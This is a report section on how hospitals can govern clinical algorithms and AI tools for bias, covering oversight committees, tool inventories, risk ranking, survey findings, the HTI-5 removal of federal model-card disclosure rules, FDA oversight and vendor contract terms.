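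Researchers disagree about how to allocate responsibility when several people contribute to a decision. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) favours joint accountability, partly because it discourages scapegoating. *A Multidisciplinary Model for Risk Management and Detection of Ageist Bias* (Cohen, Adler and Nissanholtz-Gannot, 2026) warns that spreading responsibility across vendor, hospital and clinician can dilute it, and calls for a named person to be responsible for audits. A hospital can follow both recommendations by having a committee jointly decide to use a tool, but one named person should run each audit, and one should be able to switch the tool off.

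### The executive owner and the committee

The executive owner needs a budget and enough authority to overrule a department head. A chief medical officer or chief quality officer is often a better choice than a chief information officer, because the most important decisions are about care, such as where to set a threshold and what staff should do when an alert fires. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The document recommends regular reports to the board and a designated leader with technical expertise, ideally in AI. In a large health system, the executive owner and the technical leader will usually be different people.

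Each tool also needs its own owners. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe a "business owner", who knows the clinical work the tool affects, and a "technology owner", who knows the tool. Even a purchased tool needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems appoint someone from the IT staff. A separate governance team, preferably including none of the owners, reviews the owners' plans. A small hospital may not have enough people for that, but it can at least stop the person who asked for a tool from approving it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a method for reviewing AI failures, also recommends that reviewers be independent of those who develop the tools or manage the vendors.

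No single profession can answer all the committee's questions. A clinician from the relevant department can judge whether the recommended action makes sense and what happens to patients the tool misses. A nurse or scheduler knows what staff actually do when the score appears. A statistician can judge whether the label matches the clinical aim and whether a gap between groups could be due to chance. An IT specialist knows which version is running, a compliance officer knows what the law requires, and a patient-safety officer can look for incidents the tool contributed to. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest a similar membership but do not mention statisticians, which is a serious omission because the committee has to judge bias.

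Their guidance does suggest including patients and caregivers. Even patients who do not understand calibration can explain things the data leave out and say which errors matter most to them. For example, people who miss appointments because they have no transport could tell a clinic so before it starts double-booking them. Cohen and colleagues want older patients to help set the thresholds at which possible bias triggers a review, though they concede that participation alone will not remove structural bias. One patient among ten professionals is easy to ignore, so a hospital will probably learn more if it takes particular decisions to a patient and family advisory council, recruits and pays members from the groups a tool is likely to affect, and tells them afterwards what it decided.

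The committee's power to refuse a tool should be in writing and cover pilots, free trials and new features in existing software. It also needs the power to stop a tool already in use. Since the committee may meet only once a month, the executive owner or another named person should be able to pause a tool the same day. Joyce and colleagues recommend planning a substitute workflow in advance. Without one, a committee will hesitate to switch off even a badly flawed sepsis alert, because nurses would have nothing to use in its place.

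### What the inventory records

The inventories that Joyce and colleagues found in health systems record such things as a tool's intended use, vendor, data inputs, version, approval status, owner and known risks. To comply with 92.210 and keep track of bias, a US provider should also note which inputs measure a protected characteristic and when someone last compared the tool's performance across patient groups. It should make a separate entry for each use of a tool. This invented entry describes a deterioration alert:

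| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and use | Warns of deterioration on adult wards; a score above the threshold pages the rapid-response nurse |
| Vendor and version | Record software vendor; version 2.3, installed June 2026 |
| Owners | Deputy chief nurse (business); senior informatics analyst (technology) |
| Label | Transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours |
| Inputs that measure a protected characteristic | Age |
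| Other inputs of concern | Pulse oximeter reading, which can be too high in patients with darker skin |
| Risk rank | High: full subgroup audit |
| Last subgroup audit | March 2026, on version 2.2, by age, sex, race and ethnicity; disability not tested because records code it poorly |
| If switched off | Nurses calculate an early warning score on paper |

Even a short entry like this shows what work remains. The last audit tested an earlier version of the alert, so nobody knows whether its results still hold. Nobody has checked how the alert performs for disabled patients. The paper score that would replace it is also a clinical algorithm and needs its own entry. The organisation also has to keep the owners' names current, because nobody is responsible for a tool once its owner has left.

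### How tools escape the list

Scores built into record software are easy to miss because there is no separate purchase to prompt a review. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got some of it from their record vendor. The Health Sector Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) adds that providers often cannot see all the AI components that reach them through vendors' subcontractors and open-source software. A hospital can ask its record vendor which models are active in its installation, then have an analyst compare the answer with the scores staff see on their screens.

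Many committees list only AI tools, so they miss paper formulas and simple calculators. CHAI's advice to community health centres begins with an inventory of AI tools, which would leave out a laminated triage flowchart and the older kidney-function formula. Section 92.210 covers both, so providers should ask each department, including the laboratory, which formulas, flowcharts and risk calculators it uses.

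A vendor can also add a predictive feature to software that the hospital approved years ago. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to ask vendors to disclose updates, especially those that add AI to an existing product, and a contract can require this disclosure. The hospital also needs a rule that IT staff will not switch on any new feature that scores patients or recommends care until the committee has seen it.

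Chatbots that staff adopt on their own are the hardest tools to find, because a doctor can describe a case to one on a personal phone without leaving a record in the hospital's systems. The Joint Commission's president said more than 80% of physicians use AI in their work, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A ban would be difficult to enforce, particularly if the hospital offers no alternative.

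*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, an approved language-model platform that clinicians at Duke Health in North Carolina can use to search and summarise patient records. Staff can save instructions they use often as a "SmartTask". Each task has an identifier, and the platform logs every response with its citations, cost and user feedback. If someone discovers a defect, Duke can find the users it may have affected.

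### Ranking tools by risk

Few providers can audit every tool on a complete list. In September 2026, CHAI (2026) released the third version of its Risk Categorization Tool, which helps providers rate AI systems as low, medium or high risk on a range of factors before buying or deploying them. It does not set an overall risk level, because providers differ in how much risk they will tolerate and how well they can reduce it. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for health centres, explains some of the ratings. A system is low risk on human review if a relevant expert always checks its output before anyone acts on it, and high risk if nobody checks it. A system is high risk on data transparency if the vendor shares nothing about its training data.

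These ratings are useful for safety in general but can underrate bias. On the factor that measures distance from the patient, the slides rate back-office tasks and "population health analysis" as low risk, and scheduling as medium. A hospital could easily classify the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied as population health analysis, which would give one of the best-documented cases of racial bias in medicine the lowest rating on that factor.

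A ranking rule for bias can use three questions instead:

- Does the output affect whether, when or how much care a patient receives?
- Could a wrong output cause serious harm before anyone corrects it?
- Is there a specific reason to expect unequal performance, such as race as an input, a label based on spending, an inaccurate instrument or a published warning?

A tool gets a full subgroup audit if it affects care and the answer to at least one of the other questions is yes. Using age or sex does not count as a specific reason by itself, because the ranking would then save little work.

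| Tool | Affects care? | Serious harm before correction? | Specific reason to expect bias? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward deterioration alert | Yes | Yes | Yes: oximeter readings | Full audit, first in line |
| Care-management score | Yes | Usually not | Yes: predicts cost instead of illness | Full audit |
| Appointment-booking assistant | Yes, slightly | No | Not yet | Short check |

The deterioration alert comes first because a patient it misses could die within hours. The care-management score causes harm slowly, so ranking tools only by urgency would lead the clinic to overlook it. The booking assistant resembles an example in CHAI's slides, in which patients choose a time and a staff member confirms it. The clinic should check whether older patients, disabled patients and those with limited English complete their bookings as often as others. If it later uses the assistant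 to predict which patients will miss appointments and double-book their slots, it will need to run a full audit, because the known problems with such tools give it a specific reason to expect bias.

### What US hospitals do

The main evidence on hospital practice comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those that did had models from their electronic health record vendor. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had used data from their own health system to check them for accuracy, but only 44% had done so for bias.

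Chang and colleagues, at the federal health IT office, compared the 2023 survey with the next one, which hospitals answered between April and September 2024. The share using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%. In 2023, 44% of hospitals using predictive AI tested all or most of their models for bias and another 29% tested some or a few, so the 44% figure in the *Health Affairs* study appears to count only the more thorough hospitals. By 2024, the share testing all or most models had risen to 57%, but the share testing any had barely changed, from 73% to 74%, so testing had become more thorough without becoming much more common.

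Even these figures may overstate how well hospitals check for bias. One person answered for each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and in 2024 the respondents at 21% of hospitals using predictive AI said they did not know whether anyone tested for bias. The percentages also don't show how good the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results. Both surveys predate the duties to identify and mitigate, so they cannot show how hospitals responded to those duties.

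In 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI said that a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department leaders and 55% named a designated senior executive. 74% gave more than one answer, and a quarter gave four. Sharing accountability may add useful layers of checking, but Cohen and colleagues fear that responsibility gets lost this way.

Hospitals with more money and staff are more likely to use predictive AI and to evaluate it. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or developed their own models. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones. The figure was 96% for hospitals with more than 400 beds and 59% for those with fewer than 100. Small,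 rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that did were less likely to test it for accuracy or bias.

### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

The September 2025 guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. On bias, it advises providers to ask whether a vendor's training data were representative, whether the vendor tested for bias and whether anyone has tested the tool on the populations it will serve. It then advises providers to check the tool themselves before and after deployment. The guidance is voluntary and often qualifies its advice with phrases such as "when possible". It does not limit how large a difference between groups a hospital may accept.

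In May 2026, CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks, written with help from more than 100 health-care organisations. They cover policy, organisational structures, resources, managing a tool from planning to retirement, risk assessment, data, third parties and training. In June, the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation, it covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. In August, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first to earn it (Hughes, 2026).

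The certificate applies to the organisation and does not validate individual tools, so a certified hospital could still use a biased score that it had not yet tested, or one whose bias it had found and accepted. CHAI's more than 3,000 members include vendors. Their involvement probably makes the advice more practical, but they have an interest in how much customers ask of them.

### What a review costs, and whether it helps

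Bryan Health is one of two health systems that have described their review processes in some detail. According to Joyce and colleagues, a workgroup there first decides whether a proposed tool needs full review. If it does, five groups examine it: clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has its own 12-question assessment, so a full review involves 60 questions. The workgroup combines the answers into a single risk profile for the team that will introduce the tool. Bryan was still deciding how to oversee tools after launch when the paper appeared in March 2026.

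Duke gives every tool a clinical owner and a model owner. When someone reports a safety event that may involve AI, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. Duke keeps a separate record of other concerns, including those about fairness. This record matters because a biased tool can disadvantage thousands of patients without any single case looking like a safety event.

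Joyce and colleagues do not put a price on either process. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) gives some idea of the expense. It compared scoring guides for testing a language model's answers and found that the cost of guides written by clinicians and those generated by a model differed by a factor of 1,000. The paper concludes that the availability of experts is the main limit on how much anyone can test. The cheaper, model-generated guides may work for routine checks, but a committee would need to confirm that they test for unequal treatment.

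Committees can delay tools that would serve patients better than unaided judgement, including patients in the groups the committees want to protect. Cohen and colleagues accept that committee review of routine outputs would be unworkable, and reserve it for periodic audits and cases that staff escalate. Bryan's initial triage and CHAI's risk ratings also reduce delay by letting low-risk tools through quickly.

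Duke's rules for SmartTasks require more checks as a task reaches more users. A clinician can use a personal task immediately but has to review the output every time. Before a group of roughly 6 to 20 people can use it, a local team must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety, with central review. Release to all eligible users requires approval from the governance body and continuing automated checks. Only two tasks had completed that stage by the time of the November 2026 paper, which could mean that approval is slow or that few tasks need wide release. The published criteria for the small-group stage do not include a comparison between patient groups, and 30 runs would be too few for one, because a group that makes up a tenth of patients would account for only about three of them.

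The opposite objection is that committees approve everything. They often review a tool after an executive has announced it or a department has paid for it, and a completed questionnaire can make an unexamined product look safe. Joyce and colleagues do not report how many tools Bryan or Duke refused, so we cannot tell from their account whether this happened there. A hospital can guard against both slow reviews and automatic approval by reporting to its board how long reviews take and how many tools the committee has refused, restricted or stopped. If the committee has done none of these after two years and dozens of reviews, the board should ask why. Approvals that expire unless someone completes a subgroup audit would also make it harder to forget a tool after launch.

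### Options for small providers

A clinic with one IT employee cannot staff five review groups, and the Joint Commission and CHAI do not expect it to set up a separate AI team. They encourage providers to use existing quality, safety and compliance structures. A small hospital could make AI and clinical formulas a standing item for its quality committee and start with the few tools that affect access to treatment. Joint Commission leaders explain in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) how they designed the certification to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* helps physicians without deep technical knowledge use a tool's model card to question the vendor. The card describes the tool's purpose and data and can show what the vendor tested, but it cannot show how the tool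 performs in the clinic.

Sharing staff is more promising, because expert time is the scarcest resource. CHAI advises health centres to explore shared services with their peers. Several rural hospitals could together pay for one statistician and one informatics specialist, who would review each product the hospitals have in common once and give every hospital the same questions to ask the vendor. Hospitals can also compare experiences through networks such as the Health AI Partnership or through user groups run by vendors, though customers may be less willing to criticise the vendor there. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results for certain AI tools from participating organisations and reports back to each one. Joyce and colleagues note that pooled data can reveal trends sooner than data from one organisation.

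A shared review cannot replace local knowledge, however. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so each hospital would still need to find its own after a regional expert approved the product. Someone at every site still has to record how staff use the tool and which patients it affects. Legal responsibility also stays with each provider.

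## Getting information from vendors

A committee reviewing a purchased tool needs facts that only the vendor has, such as which outcome the model predicts and whose records it was trained on. Since January 2025, US federal certification rules have required health-record software companies to disclose many of these facts about the predictive tools they supply. After that requirement ends on 28 December 2026, US providers will usually have to obtain this information through their vendor contracts.

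### Kinds of vendor opacity

Vendor opacity means that a provider cannot find out how a vendor built, tested or changed a tool. It has several causes, and disclosure removes only some of them.

Trade secrecy is the easiest barrier to remove, because the information exists and the vendor has chosen to withhold it. The vendor may fear that a competitor will copy its formula or that a critic will find a fault. But a provider seldom needs the formula to look for bias, and the label, meaning the outcome the algorithm is trained to predict, matters far more. If customers had known that the care-management algorithm predicted spending, any of them could have asked whether their Black patients had lower spending than other patients who were equally ill. A vendor can usually disclose the label, the inputs and the test results without revealing the weights that make its product valuable. It can share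 more sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement.

Some models are too complex for anyone to explain, including the people who built them. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and even if a vendor disclosed them all, a committee could not tell from them why the model suggested heart disease for one patient and anxiety for another. The useful evidence comes from testing how the model behaves on different groups of patients, which either the vendor or the provider can do.

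Often a vendor has no subgroup results to disclose because it never compared the groups. It may not have recorded patients' race, or its test data may have included too few patients from some groups. A contract that only requires the vendor to share existing results would then get the provider nothing. The contract also has to specify who will do the comparison, with which data and by when. A written admission that nobody has compared the groups is still useful, because the committee can use it to decide what to test first.

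A vendor's information can become outdated when the product is updated. The vendor may retrain the model, replace an input or change the default threshold, and describe the change to customers as routine maintenance. If the product runs on another company's language model, its behaviour can change without the vendor doing anything. A model card describes one version, so the health-care provider needs notice of each change and a version number attached to each output.

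A provider that can't get subgroup results from a vendor should find out whether the vendor is withholding them or never produced them, since the remedies differ. If the vendor says the results are confidential, the provider can ask whether they exist, which the vendor can answer without disclosing them.

### The Epic sepsis model

A vendor's own accuracy figures may be of little use to a buyer, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model shows. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of hospitals later used it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, so it was not too complex for buyers to assess. In its documentation, Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance.

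Researchers at the University of Michigan checked that claim in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model scored 0.63 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Alerts are most useful when clinicians have not yet acted, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

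Epic disputed the findings, saying that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that administrators at customer hospitals could already see the formula and its inputs. If so, access to the formula had not led those hospitals to publicise the problem. Researchers found it by comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes.

The way Epic defined and timed sepsis probably explains part of the gap. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on whether clinicians had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. An alert that depends on an antibiotic order mostly confirms what a doctor already suspects. It could also pass on bias. If doctors recognised sepsis later in one group of patients, the model would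 raise that group's scores later too.

A second Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, found that the first model's ranking score depended on when the predictions were made. The score was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for those made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture. A vendor could truthfully quote the highest figure, so before comparing products, a buyer needs to know which label, prediction times and patients each accuracy figure is based on.

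People outside Epic carried out the reassuring bias audit of the second version, years after hospitals had begun to rely on the company's predictions.

### How the federal disclosure rule worked

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review. Certification requirements therefore affect almost every US hospital.

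ONC used this power in its HTI-1 rule of January 2024. For each predictive tool that a developer supplied with certified software, the developer had to give users 31 facts, which the rule called source attributes. Together they amounted to a model card. As HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains, the descriptions had to be in plain language, and users had to be able to reach them on the screen itself, by drilling down or through a link. These are the attributes that bear most directly on bias:

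| Subject | What the developer had to describe | Use in looking for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Intended patients and uses; known risks; patients and settings to avoid | Shows whether the provider's own patients fall outside the intended group |
| Inputs | Use of race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, date of birth, social circumstances or health-status data | Helps identify the tools that 45 CFR 92.210 covers |
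| Training data | Criteria for including patients, demographic make-up, relevance to the setting | Reveals groups the model had little chance to learn about |
| Fairness work | Steps the developer took to make outputs fair and reduce bias | Shows whether anyone considered the problem |
| Test results | Validity and fairness in the developer's test data and in outside data | Gives a baseline for the provider's own audit |
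| Upkeep | How and how often the developer checks fairness, updates the tool and corrects faults | Shows when the other answers may go out of date |

The list's 31 attributes did not explicitly include the label, so a developer could describe the model's output as a "risk score" without making clear that it had trained the model to predict spending. Developers could also mark some entries as unavailable, including those on external validation.

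Coverage was also incomplete. Simpler tools based on published evidence had lighter requirements, mainly covering their source, funding, release date and use of demographic data. If a hospital connected another company's predictive tool to its record system, the record developer did not have to find out that tool's attributes. ONC considered making the software indicate when such information was missing but dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A user who found a blank card might not know whether the vendor had refused to answer or had never been asked.

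HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce risks from the predictive tools they supplied, including risks to validity, safety and fairness. They had to keep their risk-management practices and the tools' source attributes up to date.

### Why ONC removed the rule

ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the rule for Congress, gives the effective date as 28 December, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The change to predictive tools takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

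The HTI-5 final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It shortens the criterion for decision support, removing the source attributes for predictive tools, the duty to manage their risks and the duty to keep that work current (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

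ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. When it proposed the repeal, it wrote that it had no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator using a source attribute, or of any hospital removing a poor algorithm because of one. In 2024 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now saw no sign of those savings. Record-software companies had also complained that the rule burdened them but not the many other companies that sell similar tools. Their trade body, the EHR Association (2026), said it was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention the cards. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the cards.

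Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the people who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the governance, purchasing and safety teams that decide whether to use a tool, not for clinicians on a night shift. This is a strong objection, because one committee member who reads a card before purchase can protect later patients even if no nurse opens it.

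ONC also had little evidence, because it made its proposal less than a year after the cards became available and committees leave no public record of reading a card in a meeting. But the commenters' case has a similar weakness, since nobody has published figures on how often committees read the cards or rejected a tool because of them.

Nobody outside the customer hospitals could easily check how complete the cards were, either. The best evidence on clinical products predates the rule. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Stanford researchers compared Epic's documentation for 12 of its models with 15 published reporting guidelines. The typical document contained about two-fifths of the items the guidelines recommend.

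Voluntary model cards for other kinds of AI have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the cards it studied gave intended uses, fewer discussed limitations, and none explained trade-offs such as the one between accuracy and fairness. Most of the models were not medical products, so the percentages do not apply to hospital software. But they suggest that when developers choose what to disclose, they describe how a model works more fully than which groups it works poorly for.

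ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. That rule, section 92.210, applies to providers but not to vendors as such. Under HTI-5, hospitals must still identify tools that use protected characteristics, but they lose the easiest way to do so.

Vendors can still publish the same information. Drummond Group wrote in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* that contracts and market demand may keep some of the functions affected by the proposal in use, but a hospital should not count on that. Before 28 December, someone in IT should save a copy of the card for every predictive tool the hospital runs and note the version it describes.

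### What device regulation adds

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as CT scans or heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about care. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that looks for strokes on CT scans needs FDA review, while a calculator that applies a published guideline and shows its reasoning usually does not.

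Risk scores inside record software are harder to classify. In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA read the exemption narrowly and treated many scores for specific diseases as devices. In January 2026, it replaced that guidance with a more permissive version. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Tools for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alerts, still fit the exemption poorly because the clinician has little time to check the reasoning.

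The FDA's interpretation has not always determined which tools hospitals use. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. The agency did not authorise an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis until April 2024, when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The boundary may move again, as federal officials are weighing rules for medical devices that use generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that could do a doctor's work.

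The exemption gives buyers some leverage. A vendor that considers its product exempt is claiming that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's guidance suggests supporting this claim with a plain description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. A provider can ask for the same material. If the vendor says the material is a trade secret, the provider should ask how clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation without it.

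When the FDA does review a tool, it publishes a summary of the evidence, but the summary often omits what a provider needs to judge bias. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) covered 903 devices, 505 of which had a clinical performance study reported in their summaries. Of those 505, 29% had sex-specific data and 23% had age-related data.

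Vendors send the FDA more data than the agency publishes, so a vendor may have done tests that the public summary leaves out. A provider can ask the vendor for any subgroup results in its submission. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommended that vendors analyse performance by subgroup and included an example of a model card, so vendors of newer products may be able to give better answers.

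### What to put in the contract

A provider has the most influence before it signs a contract, so it should question competing vendors then. The contract should make the chosen vendor's answers binding. The terms below start with what the vendor must disclose at the outset and finish with how the provider can end the contract.

**Disclosures.** Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the source attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A provider can attach the old federal list as a schedule and add what it lacked, especially the label and how the vendor measured it. The schedule should also name inputs from instruments that are less accurate for some patients, such as pulse oximeters. The vendor should warrant that its answers are accurate, so that a false answer is a breach of contract.

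Buyers need to ask vendors further questions about language models. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a card that reports invented facts, omissions and clinically unsafe summaries. It also links each model to its training history, so buyers can check that they received the model the vendor evaluated. A vendor of a summarising tool might compare omission rates between patients who need an interpreter and those who don't.

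The contract should require the vendor to report sensitivity, false alarms and calibration for each patient group, at the threshold the provider expects to use, along with the number of patients behind each figure. Suppose a vendor reports that its alert caught 80% of sepsis cases among both White and Black patients, but its data included only 20 Black patients with sepsis. The alert caught 16 of them, which is compatible with a true sensitivity for Black patients anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If the vendor has no results for a group, the contract should set a deadline for producing them or commit the vendor to helping the provider produce them. Any work that uses the provider's records also needs terms on patient privacy.

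The contract should allow the provider to test the tool, bring in outside researchers and publish the findings. Some software contracts forbid customers to publish performance results. Federal certification rules restrict developers of certified record software from stopping customers from discussing their experience of using it, but those rules do not cover every vendor. A clear clause also avoids disputes over what counts as experience. A reasonable compromise is to give the vendor 30 days to read a draft and correct errors, but not the power to block publication.

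**Notice of updates.** The vendor should give perhaps 60 days' notice before changing the model, its inputs or its default threshold, though urgent security repairs need a shorter period. The notice should explain the change and include new subgroup results. The provider should be able to postpone the update or return to the old version while it tests the new one. For FDA-reviewed devices, the provider can ask whether the agency has approved a plan that lets the vendor make certain changes without a new review, and request a copy. A vendor whose product runs on another company's language model should name the model and version and notify the provider of any replacement.

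**Access to logs.** An audit needs a record of each score, with the patient, the time, the model version, the threshold and whether staff saw an alert. Patient-record software usually stores scores in the hospital's database, but a separate cloud product may keep them on the vendor's servers. The contract should entitle the provider to export the logs in a usable form, including after the contract ends. It should also require the vendor to keep them long enough to compare with outcomes, which means at least a year for a score that predicts illness over the next year.

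**Indemnity.** An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if someone else brings a claim. In a clause that favours the health-care provider, the vendor agrees to defend such claims and to pay damages, settlements and legal fees to the extent that the claims arise from a defect in the tool, or from bias that the vendor knew about and did not disclose. Vendors' standard contracts may instead make the customer liable. In 2009, Koppel and Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in *JAMA* that shifted liability for record software from its makers to their customers, even when the software had contributed to the harm.

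Other terms in the contract can make a generous indemnity almost worthless. One may cap the vendor's total liability at one year's fees, and a young company may lack the money or insurance to pay even that. The indemnity may also lapse if the customer modifies the tool, so a hospital that has to set its own sepsis threshold should make sure that this does not count as a modification. The indemnity may not protect the provider in court, and it does not transfer the provider's duties under section 92.210.

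The contract should let the provider switch the tool off at any time without paying a penalty or losing the rest of the software. It should also let the provider end the contract, with a refund of prepaid fees, if an audit finds a serious gap in performance between patient groups and the vendor does not correct it by an agreed date. The parties should define a serious gap in advance, for example as a difference in sensitivity of more than a stated number of percentage points, so that they don't argue about the definition once they know the result. The provider will also need time to move to a substitute.

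### What vendors are likely to refuse

No vendor will accept all of these terms, and some refusals are reasonable. A vendor cannot promise equal performance at every hospital, since results depend partly on local patients, records and thresholds. Refusals that would leave the provider unable to detect bias matter more.

| Request | Likely objection | Acceptable compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, model weights or raw training data | Trade secrets; privacy of the patients in the data | The label, inputs, a description of the training patients and subgroup results |
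| A guarantee of no bias | Results depend on local conditions | A warranty that the disclosures are accurate, and a duty to help investigate |
| Unlimited indemnity | The provider controls how staff use the tool | Cover for defects and undisclosed bias, with a higher cap than for other claims |
| A right to postpone updates | All customers run the same cloud version | Advance notice, and a right to suspend the tool during testing |
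| Freedom to publish | Customers may make mistakes that damage sales | Time for the vendor to comment, without a veto |

A large health system may be able to negotiate most of these compromises. A clinic or small hospital will often have to accept the standard contract, since an electronic health record vendor is unlikely to rewrite it for a 40-bed hospital. Small buyers have more leverage if they submit one set of terms through a shared purchasing group, and some may be able to join an affiliated health system's contract.

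Even a buyer that cannot change a word of the contract can ask for written answers before it signs. These questions take a vendor little time if it knows its product:

- What outcome does the model predict, and how did you measure it?
- Which inputs record race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and which are close substitutes?
- For which groups have you compared sensitivity and calibration, and how many patients were in each?
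- Did you test the same version that we would use?
- How will you tell us when the tool changes?
- Can we export the scores and switch the tool off?

A blank template can make the request more concrete. *SMART* offers one for clinical AI, with fields for intended use, the patients in the data, performance, safe use and monitoring plans. Its example card describes a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease over 12 months and is intended only for hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis. A clinic could see from the card that the model is not meant for younger or undiagnosed patients.

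Small buyers also have free sources of information. They can read the FDA summary if there is one, look for independent studies, and ask two or three current customers whether they have compared results by patient group. They should keep copies of their requests to the vendor, even unanswered ones, and of any replies, including refusals. These records may help to show reasonable efforts under section 92.210.

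### When to decline the purchase

A vendor's failure to answer a question matters most when the provider has no other way to get the information. A hospital can reasonably buy a tool without subgroup results if the vendor states what label the tool was trained to predict, lets the hospital export the tool's scores and agrees to a trial in which staff do not act on them. The hospital can then produce the subgroup results itself. It can also accept a secret formula if it has good evidence of how the tool performs for patients like its own.

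A hospital should decline a tool that affects access to care if the vendor will not reveal the label, which is the outcome the model was trained to predict. Without it, the hospital cannot tell whether a high score means that a patient is ill, expensive or likely to receive treatment, and even a careful audit could measure the wrong thing. The hospital should also decline if the vendor has no subgroup results and forbids or prevents local testing, because nobody could find bias before it harmed patients. A vendor that can change the model without notice and will not let customers switch it off poses a similar problem, even if the model performs well now.

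For low-risk tools these standards can be looser. An appointment-booking assistant does not justify months of negotiation.

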